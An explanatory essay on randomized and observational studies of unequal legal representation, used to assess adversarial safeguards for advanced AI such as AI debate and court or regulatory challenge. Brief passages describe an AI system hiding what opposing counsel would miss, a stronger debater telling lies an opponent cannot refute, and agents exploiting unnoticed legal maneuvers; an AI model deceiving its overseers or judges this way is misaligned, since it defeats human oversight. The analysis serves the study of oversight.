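# What Evidence on Unequal Legal Representation Shows About Safeguards Against Advanced AI

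## What is a representation gap, and what would extending it to advanced AI mean?

Courts in the United States decide cases by an adversarial process, in which opposing parties present evidence and argument to a neutral decision-maker (the adjudicator). The adjudicator investigates little and relies on each side to find flaws in the other's case. Researchers have spent decades measuring what happens when one side is poorly placed to do that, most often because it has no lawyer. Several proposals for overseeing advanced AI systems rely on the same mechanism, so the court evidence may bear on what would happen if one side were more capable than any lawyer.

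Representation is very unequal in eviction cases. *A Descriptive Analysis of Tenant Right to Counsel Law and Praxis 2017–2024* (Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that landlords file about 3.6 million cases a year and that, across studies, 83 percent of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 4 percent of tenants. For *No Right to Counsel*, von Geldern and Martin (2026) interviewed 23 tenants in Washington State who had lost by default, most of them because they had not answered the summons or had missed a hearing. One tenant, whom they call Hector, had worked for decades as a property manager and knew evictions well from the landlord's side. When his own landlord moved to evict him, the rules required him to respond in writing to the court and to the landlord's attorney, but he gave a letter to the property management company instead. The court ruled against him shortly afterwards,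 and the company told him it had never received anything.

Hector and his landlord were the parties, and the court was the adjudicator. In other settings the adjudicator may be a jury, a tribunal officer, or the person or model that judges a debate between AI systems. A representation gap is the difference in outcomes between parties with a lawyer and comparable parties with a weaker lawyer or none. The court never weighed Hector's account against his landlord's, because he never presented it. Von Geldern and Martin report that about half of all tenants take no part in their eviction cases, so a lawyer helps partly by getting the client to participate at all.

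### Measuring the gap

The word "comparable" is important in that definition. New York City passed the first law giving tenants a right to a lawyer in eviction cases in 2017, and by June 2026, 21 cities, two counties and five states had such laws, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Eviction Right to Counsel and Eviction Defense Programs* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Evictions Up, Representation Down* (2025) calls the city's program incredibly effective because 89 percent of households with an attorney remained stably housed in 2024. The program may be that effective, but the 89 percent figure cannot establish it, because some of those households would have kept their homes without an attorney, and there is no way to tell from the figure how many.

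Comparing the 89 percent with the rate for tenants without lawyers would not isolate the effect of having a lawyer either. In the 970 Washington cases that von Geldern and Martin coded, tenants who filed a written response were much more likely to have a lawyer. Tenants who manage to file one may also be healthier, be better organized or have a better defense, and any of these could help them win. Benfer and colleagues note that much of the older research does not account for such differences.

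Random assignment deals with the problem because a lottery decides who is offered a lawyer. With enough cases, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, so a difference in outcomes that is too large for chance must come from the offer. Some people turn the offer down and others find a lawyer elsewhere, so researchers separate the offer effect (what the offer itself changes) from the effect of using a lawyer. Benfer and colleagues report that randomized trials have largely found better court outcomes for people assigned a lawyer.

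Studies also state the size of a gap in different units. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 tenants keep their homes without a lawyer and 60 of every 100 keep them with one. The gap is 20 percentage points. Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if *p* is the chance of winning with a lawyer and *q* the chance without,

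odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

For these tenants, the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or 2.25. If a lawyer instead raises the chance from 90 to 96 percent, the gain shrinks to 6 points, but the odds ratio rises to about 2.7. Near certainty, an advantage can therefore level off in percentage points while still growing as an odds ratio.

Confusing chances with odds produces some strange claims. Von Geldern and Martin repeat a figure, which they trace to the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur, that people with attorneys are on average 540 percent more likely to get a good result in civil cases. If that refers to chances, they would be 6.4 times as likely to win, which is impossible wherever people without lawyers already win more than about 16 percent of the time. The figure is possible if it refers to odds, in which case it would raise a 40 percent chance to about 81 percent.

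### Why the experienced side tends to win

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 essay by the law professor Marc Galanter, is the best-known account of why these contests are uneven. Galanter divides litigants into "one-shotters", such as tenants, who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", such as landlords, who go often and for whom no single case matters much. The repeat player writes the lease, has specialists at hand, knows the clerks, and can absorb an occasional loss. It can also settle the cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight the ones likely to set a good one, so that over the years the rules come to favor it. Galanter doubts that lawyers fully offset these advantages, since repeat players buy more and better legal help and keep it for longer. Courts add to the advantage by staying passive and treating the parties as if they had equal money, skill and means of investigation.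 He cites observers of a Detroit landlord-tenant court who found that judges ordinarily did not question the landlord's claims when the tenant had no lawyer, while clerks helped landlords fill in their forms.

Galanter offered all this as conjecture, drawn from what he called unsystematic gleanings. In his account, most of a party's advantage comes from its position, and personal competence matters only at the margin. Hector, for example, had decades of experience on the repeat player's side, but very little of it carried over when he became the tenant. If Galanter is right, a representation gap does not measure skill alone, and a much more skilled AI system would not automatically have more of whatever produced the gap.

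### Safeguards that depend on an opponent

An adversarial safeguard is any arrangement that relies on an opposing party to expose what a capable actor gets wrong or hides. An ordinary lawsuit can serve as one. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder hands market research, product design and fundraising to a team of AI agents, programs that pursue goals on their own, and leaves them to work unsupervised. The agents scrape websites and search patent databases for ideas. If a patent holder sued and the startup had its agents prepare the defense, the court would rely on the patent holder's lawyers to show where the design came from and which parts of the defense were false, rather than investigate the agents' work itself. Kolt expects AI agents to use courts on their own behalf too, although they currently lack the legal standing to sue. He also quotes a warning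 from the security researcher Bruce Schneier that AI systems told to make the most profit the law allows may find maneuvers that people never notice, in which case opposing counsel could not object to them.

A regulator's hearing works in a similar way. A developer might apply for permission to deploy a system and file a long safety analysis, much of it written by the system itself, while agency staff or an outside group looks for flaws. This requires an opponent who shows up and can keep doing so. Galanter thought his analysis would also apply to regulation, and he mentions a dispute about parking near a pier in which the rules came to favor the shipping company and the longshoremen, who were always there, over occasional visitors.

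AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, is the proposal that depends most openly on an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. The method depends on the paper's central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

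Their example is a choice of vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge initially prefers Bali. The first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew neither fact at the start and did not need to, because each debater had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other's case. The judge also does not have to hear every consideration about Bali and Alaska. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, and if both have argued well, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they did not pursue.

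Irving and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form by replacing the human judge with *H*, a quick procedure that returns yes or no. Alone, *H* can answer only the questions *q* that it can settle directly, as *H*(*q*). With one adviser who supplies a supporting statement *x*, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) ("there is an *x* that makes *H* say yes").

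An opponent who may reply with any statement *y* changes this to

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) ("there is an *x* that makes *H* say yes whatever *y* the opponent picks").

Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which is all the judge has to check.

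The authors call these results only analogies, since real systems will not play perfectly and people are not reliable procedures. They also consider legal argument a useful analogy, because experts in court explain matters to judges and juries who know little about them. They write that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. They note that a lawyer has to argue the client's side, whereas a debater in their game may choose any answer, including its opponent's.

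### From lawyers to something better than a lawyer

Parties with lawyers do better than comparable parties without them, and parties with better lawyers may do better still. The inference for AI is that skill wins cases, so a system more skilled than the best lawyer should win even more often. A safeguard that depends on a human opponent should then get weaker as the system becomes more skilled.

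For that to follow, the measured advantage has to come from skill, and not mostly from position or from people like Hector dropping out before the argument starts. The pattern also has to hold beyond the range of the data. The studies compare laypeople with lawyers, or weaker lawyers with better ones, and humans decide the cases. The adversary at issue is more capable than any lawyer and than the judge. It is close to what Kolt calls superintelligence, meaning AI agents that generally outperform humans at cognitive tasks and economically valuable work.

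A capability gap, meaning a difference in relevant skill, can lie between the two parties or between a party and the adjudicator. Being "above the judge" is therefore a separate condition from being "above every lawyer", though the two are easy to confuse. In an eviction case where only one side has a lawyer, the gap between the parties is wide, but the judge usually has legal training too and can follow what the lawyer says. The AI cases change both gaps, but not all cases change them in the same direction.

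| Contest | Gap between the parties | Gap between the stronger party and the adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant alone against a landlord's lawyer | Wide | Small, since the judge usually knows the law |
| Weaker lawyer against a better one | Modest | Small before a judge, wider before a jury |
| Superior AI against human counsel | Wider than any in the court studies | Wide |
| Two equally capable AIs in a debate | None | Wide |

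People often confuse the last two rows. When a superior AI faces human counsel, the contest is unmatched, and the worry is that the human side will miss what the AI hides. Two equally superior AIs before a human judge are matched opponents, meaning opposed parties of about equal capability, however far both exceed the adjudicator. Irving and colleagues' proposal requires matched opponents. They write that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute, so they have the same model play both sides. Opponents in court can also be matched if both parties can afford the same system. Hector's case is poor evidence about either of these matched arrangements, just as it is poor evidence about a trial with a good attorney on each side.

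Making the debaters equally capable does not make the judge any better at evaluating their arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729, and the other says that lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The debaters must keep narrowing their disagreement until it comes down to a single step of logic that the judge can check, possibly without knowing what the words in it mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and they say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

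As the stronger side's skill keeps rising, in a matched or an unmatched contest, three things could happen to its advantage. It may keep growing, with each increase in skill bringing the chance of winning closer to certainty. It may reach saturation, a point beyond which more skill brings almost no further gain, because the stronger side already makes nearly every argument that could change the result. Or the adjudicator's understanding may impose a ceiling, a limit on a party's chance of winning that no amount of skill can pass, because an argument cannot persuade an adjudicator who cannot follow it.

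## How much does having a lawyer change the outcome?

In randomized trials, offering someone a lawyer has sometimes made no detectable difference and has sometimes raised the chance of success by about 37 percentage points. Such trials are rare. Most of the older research compares people who had lawyers with people who did not. After a trial of their own surprised them, Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of these comparisons, on subjects from bankruptcy to special education, in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012). They found almost none trustworthy, though they noted that the results were not necessarily wrong. The studies they did trust used random assignment: two experiments in juvenile courts, published in 1972, and one with Manhattan tenants facing eviction, published in 2001.

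### Unemployment benefits in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, a state official called a claims adjuster makes the first decision on a claim for unemployment benefits. The worker or the former employer, whichever loses, can appeal. The appeal is a new hearing before an administrative law judge, and it often takes less than an hour. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run office supervised by the law school's clinical staff, represented workers at these hearings for free and had more callers than it could help. From 2008 to 2010, Greiner and Pattanayak used a lottery to decide which callers the Bureau would offer to represent. Of the 207 workers in their analysis, 78 received an offer, and the other 129 received contact details for other organizations that might take their cases.

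Among workers with an offer, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the rest. If the offer had made no difference to anyone, the lottery alone would have produced a gap at least that large about half the time. The 95 percent interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. Adjusting for the workers' backgrounds narrows it to between a loss of 6 and a gain of 9. The offer may have helped a little, but probably not a lot.

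The bureau's offer did slow the cases down, by about 40 percent, because student lawyers need time to investigate and prepare, and they ask for postponements. A worker whom the agency had wrongly turned down received nothing while waiting. Greiner and Pattanayak conclude that, in purely financial terms, the workers the bureau reached might have been better off without its offer.

They do not think the students did a bad job. The bureau chose its members from many applicants, and one of the judges said that "the Harvard kids know their cases". They concede that a lawyer with many years of practice in these hearings might have done better, but the fees are so low that very few such lawyers exist.

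### The effect of an offer and the effect of a lawyer

The difference between the two win rates, 4.7 points before rounding, measures the effect of being offered a representative, not of having one. More than 90 percent of the workers with an offer ended up with a representative, but so did about 39 percent of those without an offer, who found help elsewhere. The second figure could be as high as 60 percent, because the state could not say whether people who dropped out before the hearing had a representative.

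A standard correction divides the offer effect by the difference in representation that the offer produced:

effect of use = (win rate with an offer − win rate without) ÷ (share represented with an offer − share represented without).

The result applies only to people who would use a representative if offered one and would otherwise go without. It is also valid only if the offer changes outcomes solely by getting people represented. For the unemployment trial, dividing 4.7 points by 0.51 gives about 9 points. Greiner and Pattanayak used a more elaborate method and got a 95 percent interval from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which they call too wide to be useful.

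Correcting for people who went without a lawyer despite an offer, or found one without an offer, can change the estimated effect a good deal. Stapleton and Teitelbaum ran the 1972 experiments in two juvenile courts, which they called Zenith and Gotham. In Zenith, the offer of a lawyer reduced the share of young people found delinquent from 56 to 40 percent. But about 18 percent of those with an offer had no lawyer, and 39 percent of those without an offer found one, so the offer raised the share with a lawyer by only about 43 points. Dividing 16 points by 0.43 suggests that using a lawyer lowered the chance of a delinquency finding by about 37 points, more than twice the effect of the offer. In the Manhattan trial, 44 percent of the tenants with an offer had no lawyer, because the organizers at first tried to sort cases by need. There too, the effect of using a lawyer would be nearly double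 the effect of the offer.

The effect of offering a lawyer matters to a legal aid office deciding how to spend its money, because the offer is all it controls. To learn what a skilled advocate adds to a contest, we need the effect of using a lawyer, which the trials measure less precisely.

Many readers of early drafts told Greiner and Pattanayak to ignore the offers and simply compare workers who had representation with workers who did not. The two refused, because finding a lawyer after the bureau has said no takes energy and persistence, which probably help at a hearing too. To take invented numbers, suppose that 39 of every 100 callers are "go-getters" (Greiner and Pattanayak's term), who always find a lawyer and win 85 percent of the time. The other 61 win 65 percent of the time, and having a lawyer doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. Callers as a whole would then win about 73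 percent of their cases, which is close to the real figure. Yet among callers without an offer, those with lawyers would have a win rate 20 points higher than those without, only because go-getters are the ones who find lawyers.

Bob Sable objected in a published response that some of these workers had not needed to show initiative, because the students had passed their names to another legal aid organization, which then called them. Greiner and Pattanayak replied that the students may have done this for the callers with the most sympathetic stories, who were more likely to win anyway. If so, the students' choices, rather than the workers' initiative, would bias the comparison.

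Lawyers also choose their cases. If an office takes the strongest cases, representation will look more valuable than it is, and if it takes people in the worst trouble, representation will look less valuable than it is. When a judge appoints counsel mainly in cases where a harsh outcome already seems likely, people with lawyers can do worse on average even if every lawyer helps. Researchers try to adjust for such differences statistically, but Greiner and Pattanayak think nobody yet knows what to measure as a stand-in for persistence or articulateness. They had hoped to use education, but it predicted very little.

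### Two eviction trials, two results

A Boston Bar Association task force set up two pilot programs to see what would happen if people facing eviction had a right to a lawyer. Both had more applicants than places, so the researchers could again assign offers of a lawyer at random. Most applicants were tenants, and a few were former owners still living in their homes after foreclosure.

*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports on the pilot in which most cases went to a specialized Housing Court. All 184 occupants had first attended a class on eviction procedure or met with a staff attorney. The lottery then gave 85 of them an offer of full representation and referred the other 99 to a "lawyer for the day", who would negotiate for them in the hallway and sit beside them in mediation, but would not file motions or speak to the judge.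 The first group received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time and the second an estimated 1.7 hours.

The extra hours made no visible difference. The landlord or other owner ended up with the home in 67 percent of the cases with an offer of full representation and 66 percent of the others. In the disputes about money that went to court, occupants offered full representation saved about 1.8 months' rent and the others about 1.6. The researchers' widest estimate of the effect on who kept the home ranges from 9 percentage points in one direction to 7 in the other. That range depends on their statistical model, and a plain calculation from the two percentages gives about 14 points either way. Greiner and colleagues say that a trial of this size was likely to detect only large differences.

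*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) describes the other pilot, which took place in an ordinary District Court. In it, 76 occupants received an offer of full representation and 53 did not. Everyone had a class and some help with forms, but there was no lawyer for the day, and 96 percent of the group without an offer had no further legal help. Occupants kept their homes in 66 percent of the cases with an offer and 38 percent of those without. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect between 11 and 45 percentage points. Occupants with an offer also saved an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the rest.

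The two results do not contradict each other, because the comparison groups had different amounts of help. If the whole explanation were that a few hours with a lawyer help as much as full representation, and that both are much better than nothing, both Housing Court groups should have done about as well as the fully represented group in District Court. But only about a third of them kept their homes, which is closer to the result for District Court occupants on their own. Greiner and colleagues point this out but warn that the comparison is risky, because nobody assigned cases to the two courts at random.

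| Trial | Offer | Comparison group | Represented: offer / no offer | Outcome: offer / no offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile court, "Zenith" | Lawyer | No offer | 82% / 39% | Found delinquent: 40% / 56% |
| Juvenile court, "Gotham" | Lawyer | No offer | 83% / 11% | No discernible difference |
| Unemployment appeals | Supervised law student | List of other providers | Over 90% / about 39% | Won: 76% / 72% |
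| Housing Court | Full representation | Lawyer for the day | 82% / 8% (full representation) | Kept home: 33% / 34% |
| District Court | Full representation | Class and help with forms | 93% / 4% | Kept home: 66% / 38% |

New York City's program provides evidence on a much larger scale, though without a lottery. The city introduced free lawyers for tenants one group of ZIP codes at a time. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* (Cassidy and Currie, 2023) used this staggered start as a quasi-experiment (a comparison created by circumstances rather than by researchers). It compared changes in outcomes where the program had begun with changes where tenants were still waiting for it. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to face a judgment giving the landlord possession or a warrant for their eviction, and the courts ordered them to pay less. Unlike the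 city's 89 percent figure, this evidence includes a comparison group, but it assumes that outcomes in the different ZIP codes would have followed similar paths without the program.

### Why the results differ so much

Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that the Harvard bureau was mostly reaching people who did not need it. To get help, workers had to find the bureau's number, call, and get through an interview. Workers who did this but were not offered representation won 65 percent of the appeals they brought themselves, compared with 47 percent for workers across the state. When the employer appealed, they won 83 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent statewide. These comparisons are imperfect because the bureau worked only in the Boston area and took only disputes about eligibility. In the District Court trial, by contrast, the legal aid office wrote to people soon after their landlords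 had sued them.

That office also screened its cases, putting forward only those where it thought a lawyer would turn a loss into a win. The Housing Court office did not, and it argued that this explained why its lawyers appeared to add nothing. Greiner and colleagues doubt this, because even a mixed group should contain some winnable cases, and those should have produced at least some difference. But the office's explanation seems stronger than they allow. If one in four Housing Court cases had been like those in the District Court, the expected difference would have been only about 7 points, which could easily go undetected in a trial with 184 cases.

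A lawyer also has less to add when the judge does part of what the lawyer would otherwise do for the worker, as in unemployment hearings. The claims adjuster has already collected the documents before the hearing. At the three hearings that Greiner and Pattanayak watched, the judge explained the issue and questioned each witness before letting the parties ask anything. The usual ban on hearsay did not apply. Some judges did not look at the representatives' written arguments until they had drafted a decision, because they feared confusing the arguments with the evidence.

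In Gotham, too, the judge dominated the proceedings, and offering a lawyer had no discernible effect. Stapleton and Teitelbaum's less reassuring explanation was that lawyers could do little because the court's informality allowed judges to discourage them from insisting on their clients' rights, such as the right to remain silent or to confront witnesses.

The Housing Court may have had a similar problem. The parties almost always went through "mediation" with a court employee before a dispute reached the judge. The employee investigated the facts, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If that failed, the judge pressed them to settle. Of the 137 cases that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence.

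An active adjudicator can therefore shrink the representation gap either by helping the party without a lawyer or by leaving the lawyer little room to act. The gap looks the same in both cases, but the weaker party is better off in the first and loses protection in the second.

The lawyers' style may also matter. In District Court, occupants offered full representation filed an average of 1.4 motions before judgment, about eight times as many as their Housing Court counterparts. They demanded a jury in 81 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent in Housing Court, where the lawyers preferred to negotiate and avoided making things difficult for the court or the landlord. Greiner and colleagues suspect that pressure worked better. They add that nobody could have known this beforehand, since a lawyer who keeps appearing before the same judge might gain from staying on good terms. Jury demands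 alone cannot explain the District Court result, because 74 percent of the occupants without an offer made them too, but landlords may take the threat of a jury trial more seriously when it comes from a lawyer. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary of the Housing Court trial, notes that the researchers could not separate the effect of the lawyers' style from that of how much help they gave.

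A lawyer can make a large difference even when the law is simple. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that people could manage unemployment hearings without a lawyer partly because the issues were straightforward. But Degnan, Ferriss, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers*, studied people in Philadelphia whose divorces also raised few legal difficulties. About 46 percent of those randomly assigned a free lawyer ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with about 9 percent of the others. The obstacle was the procedure for getting a divorce, which many people could not complete alone.

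Giving one side a lawyer can also affect how well the other side prepares. The Harvard students needed the employer's file on the worker, and they sometimes had the worker ask for it because a letter from a law office might have reminded the employer about the appeal and prompted it to send a lawyer. The gap measured in a trial of this kind may therefore include the opponent's response.

These results vary too much to give a typical effect of having a lawyer that could be extended to a more capable adversary. In the Housing Court trial, seven times as much lawyer time produced no measurable benefit, but that doesn't necessarily mean the lawyers had run out of useful arguments. The extra hours came from lawyers of ordinary ability working cautiously, and more time is not the same as more skill. The District Court result also suggests that better outcomes were possible for at least some occupants.

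### Winning and deserving to win

Nearly all these studies measure who won, but an adversarial safeguard has to meet a different standard because its purpose is to prevent wrong decisions. In the invented example from earlier, 40 in every 100 tenants keep their homes without a lawyer and 60 in every 100 do with one. The representation gap is 20 points regardless of how many tenants the law entitles to stay. If it entitles 60, lawyers may have corrected 20 mistakes, but if it entitles only 40, lawyers have caused 20.

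A gap of zero is just as ambiguous. Lawyers might make no difference to anyone, or they might rescue ten tenants with good defenses while ten others with good defenses lose because their lawyers settled too readily. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know which tenants should have won.

Greiner and colleagues face this problem when they interpret the Housing Court trial. In their first reading, about two thirds of the occupants should have lost their homes given the facts and the law, and a lawyer for the day was enough to reach that result. In their second, too many occupants lost, and neither kind of lawyer prevented it. They lean toward the second reading because of the comparison with District Court, but that comparison shows only that different people in a different court won more often.

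The District Court gain is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of it may have come from lawyers exposing weak claims by landlords, and some from pressure to settle. Housing lawyers told the researchers that jury trials are harder to schedule, and that the resulting delay can help an occupant. A landlord with a good claim might settle to avoid the delay. A more capable adversary could use the same tactic, and its success would not be evidence that its arguments were true.

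The unemployment trial provides slightly more evidence on whether the judges' decisions were right, because the state reported the results of further appeals. About 35 of the 207 cases were appealed again, and the judge's decision stood in 31 of the 32 that had finished. This is weak evidence that the decisions were right, because most losing parties never appealed and a higher body can let a decision stand without re-examining the facts.

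Before the lottery, the students also rated the strength of each worker's case from one to five. These ratings were the trial's closest approximation to an independent measure of who deserved to win, although each came from a single telephone interview with one side. Greiner and Pattanayak's estimates became no more precise when they added the ratings to their analysis, which suggests that the ratings did little to predict who would win. Perhaps the students could not judge a case by telephone, or perhaps the hearings did not reliably favor the stronger case.

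## What do lawyers do that changes outcomes, and does AI drafting supply it?

In ordinary civil cases, much of a lawyer's value seems to come from knowing the procedure and getting the court to follow its own rules. The randomized trials could not show this directly because they did not separate the effects of the different tasks a lawyer performs. Since late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to use generative AI for one of those tasks, drafting fluent legal documents. Far more people now sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, but their results have barely changed.

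### Law, procedure and standing with the court

The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur has combined the existing studies twice. *The Impact of Counsel* (Sandefur 2010) pooled 12 American studies covering 72,337 decided cases, from evictions and small claims to asylum requests. People with lawyers won more often in every study, but the odds ratio ranged from 1.19 to 13.79. Sandefur describes the highest figure as being almost fourteen times more likely to win, which treats odds as probabilities. Similar wording may explain the puzzling 540 percent figure that von Geldern and Martin repeat. Only one study used random assignment, so the ratios do not isolate the effect of having a lawyer.

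To explain why the gap varied, Sandefur used a survey in which Chicago lawyers rated how hard the documents and procedures in their own field would be for an educated layperson. The odds ratio was about 1.4 in welfare hearings, which belong to a field rated easier than average. In fields of average complexity, it was 6.5 in trial courts and 7.6 in tribunals and small claims courts, even though reformers had designed those forums for people without lawyers. This suggests that lawyers help partly by handling paperwork that confuses laypeople. But asylum requests made up about nine in ten of the cases and dominate the trial-court figure, and the figure for tribunals and small claims courts rests on only about 600 cases. None of the studies covered a field that lawyers consider highly complex.

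The second synthesis, Sandefur's *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), combined 17 studies and about 18,000 cases. This time she put bounds on the effect of lawyers, which avoids assuming that people with and without lawyers are otherwise alike. In a hypothetical court, half the litigants have lawyers and win 70 percent of the time, while the other half win 40 percent of the time. With lawyers, the second group might have won anywhere from none to all of their cases, so the overall win rate if everyone had a lawyer would be between 35 and 85 percent. By the same reasoning, it would be between 20 and 70 percent if nobody had one. Lawyers could therefore do anything from lowering the win rate by 35 percentage points to raising it by 65.

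Narrowing such a range takes more assumptions or more studies, and Sandefur looked for what she calls a domain of consensus among the studies. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*, she calls the impact of lawyers "potentially very large", and "spectacular" compared with people's attempts to represent themselves. Her conclusion is more cautious than those words may suggest, because she was comparing broad ranges of outcomes rather than single numbers.

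Sandefur separates substantive expertise (knowledge of the law and of legal argument) from relational expertise (knowledge of how a particular court and its people work, and standing with them). She counts procedural rules as part of substantive expertise, so a lawyer's advantage could come from legal doctrine, procedure or relationships. According to Sida Liu's 2016 review of the study in the online journal Jotwell, Sandefur estimated lawyers' potential impact under a separate set of assumptions for each. Doctrine explained surprisingly little of the advantage. Lawyers made the most difference when they handled procedures that lawyers find simple, and when their presence helped courts follow their own rules.

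Hector made a procedural mistake when he sent his answer to the wrong place. Sandefur told the University of Illinois News Bureau that lawyers in such cases know "how to move paper around" and which office to go to when. She also said that busy eviction and immigration courts often stop following their own procedures and rules of evidence, and that when a lawyer turns up, people in the courtroom start to think they should perhaps apply the law.

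Relational expertise can also help a client for reasons that have little to do with the case. Judges come to trust lawyers who appear before them often, and in Sandefur's account a lawyer can act as an endorsement of a client whom the court might otherwise see as a delinquent or a malingerer. The endorsement corrects an error if the judge would otherwise have been unfairly dismissive, but if not, it only gives one side an advantage.

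### A threshold that most advocates clear

Some people without a lawyer lose because they miss a deadline or never put their defense in a form the court can use. Any competent advocate would prevent these mistakes, and one ten times better at legal argument would prevent the same ones. If such mistakes explain most of the gap in outcomes between people with and without lawyers, we can learn very little from the gap about how much superior argument helps.

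Comparing people with and without lawyers cannot show whether the chance of winning rises steadily with skill or jumps and then levels off, because the comparison covers only two levels of skill. Advocates who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and union representatives, provide a rough third level. Sandefur found that lawyers did better than these advocates on average, but that the difference was much smaller than the one between lawyers and people on their own. That looks more like leveling off than a steady rise, although experienced advocates may know as much as a lawyer about the few kinds of case they handle.

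Liu warns against concluding that deep legal knowledge is worth little. In the more sophisticated fields, clients are often repeat players who already know the procedure, so lawyers have less of this basic help to give. The 2015 synthesis also treats all lawyers alike, so it cannot compare brilliant ones with ordinary ones. It shows that doctrine is not what most people without lawyers are missing, but these studies hardly address whether better legal argument would change the result once both sides know the procedure.

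A threshold also depends on the procedure. If a very capable party could make a case much more complicated, for example with thousands of filings, an ordinary lawyer might fall below the threshold too. The gap would then reopen for the same reason it opens for tenants, even if the capable party's arguments were no better.

### Strategy and the other side's representative

In *Lawyers, Power, and Strategic Expertise* (2016), Shanahan, Carpenter and Mark studied 1,794 unemployment appeals filed in the District of Columbia in 2012 and recorded whether each side had a representative. Greiner and Pattanayak's trial of similar cases in Massachusetts did not account for whether the employer had a representative.

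| Who had a representative | Cases the worker won |
|---|---|
| Worker only | 88.3% |
| Both sides | 79.3% |
| Neither side | 61.0% |
| Employer only | 63.7% |

On these figures, an employer gains almost nothing from a representative when the worker has none. But only about half of the employers' representatives came to the hearing. Employers won 46 percent of the time when their representative came and about 24 percent when the representative did not. Workers won 90.5 percent of cases in which only their own representative appeared and about 41 percent of those in which only the employer's did. The value of an advocate seems to depend heavily on who is on the other side, and a study that records only one side's lawyer averages over these differences.

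Nobody assigned these representatives at random. An employer, for example, may send its representative only to the hearings it expects to win. It therefore seems too optimistic to argue, as Shanahan and colleagues do, that comparing only represented parties avoids selection bias.

Shanahan and colleagues also found that represented employers who used the available evidentiary procedures, such as presenting testimony or disclosing documents, won more often than those who did not. Represented workers who used some of these procedures won less often. They explain this with a third kind of expertise, strategic expertise, which is the judgment to combine knowledge of the rules with knowledge of the people and decide what to do in a particular case.

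When an employer says it fired someone for misconduct, for instance, the employer has to prove the misconduct. The worker is often wise to say as little as possible, because testifying may supply the missing proof. A good representative might therefore keep the worker from testifying and then ask the judge to rule that the employer has not proved its case. The tribunal also requires each side to send its documents to the other at least three days before the hearing, but exempts documents that only rebut the other side's evidence. Someone who knows only the main rule might hand over everything, while a good representative might hold some documents back.

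There is a simpler explanation for the pattern, though. The study includes cases in which one or both sides missed the hearing. If the employer was absent, the worker's representative may have had no reason to present much evidence and would probably have won anyway. If the employer brought witnesses, the representative had to respond, and the case was harder to win. Presenting evidence would then be correlated with losing even if every representative made the best possible choice.

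If strategic expertise is real, it would still matter a great deal, because there is no obvious limit to how much better an advocate could get at judging when to speak and when to stay silent. It is also an awkward skill for an adversarial safeguard to rely on, because the safeguard is supposed to bring out facts, and the representative in these examples helps the client by lawfully keeping them from the judge.

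### More lawsuits, similar results

Generative AI offers a rough test of what people without lawyers are missing. A chatbot can explain the law, suggest a claim and write a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), but it has no reputation with the judge and does not attend the hearing. If people who represent themselves mainly lacked legal knowledge and good drafting, they should now be doing better.

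*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer stayed around 11 percent for about two decades but had reached 16.8 percent by the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to about 41,500, while the number with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly constant. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court. It was concentrated in areas where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent from areas such as patents.

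Activity within the cases also grew. Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing. A case with a self-represented party generated an average of 16.9 entries in its first 180 days before generative AI and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Because there were also more cases, the total per court rose by 158 percent. Entries per case also rose by 23 percent where both sides had lawyers.

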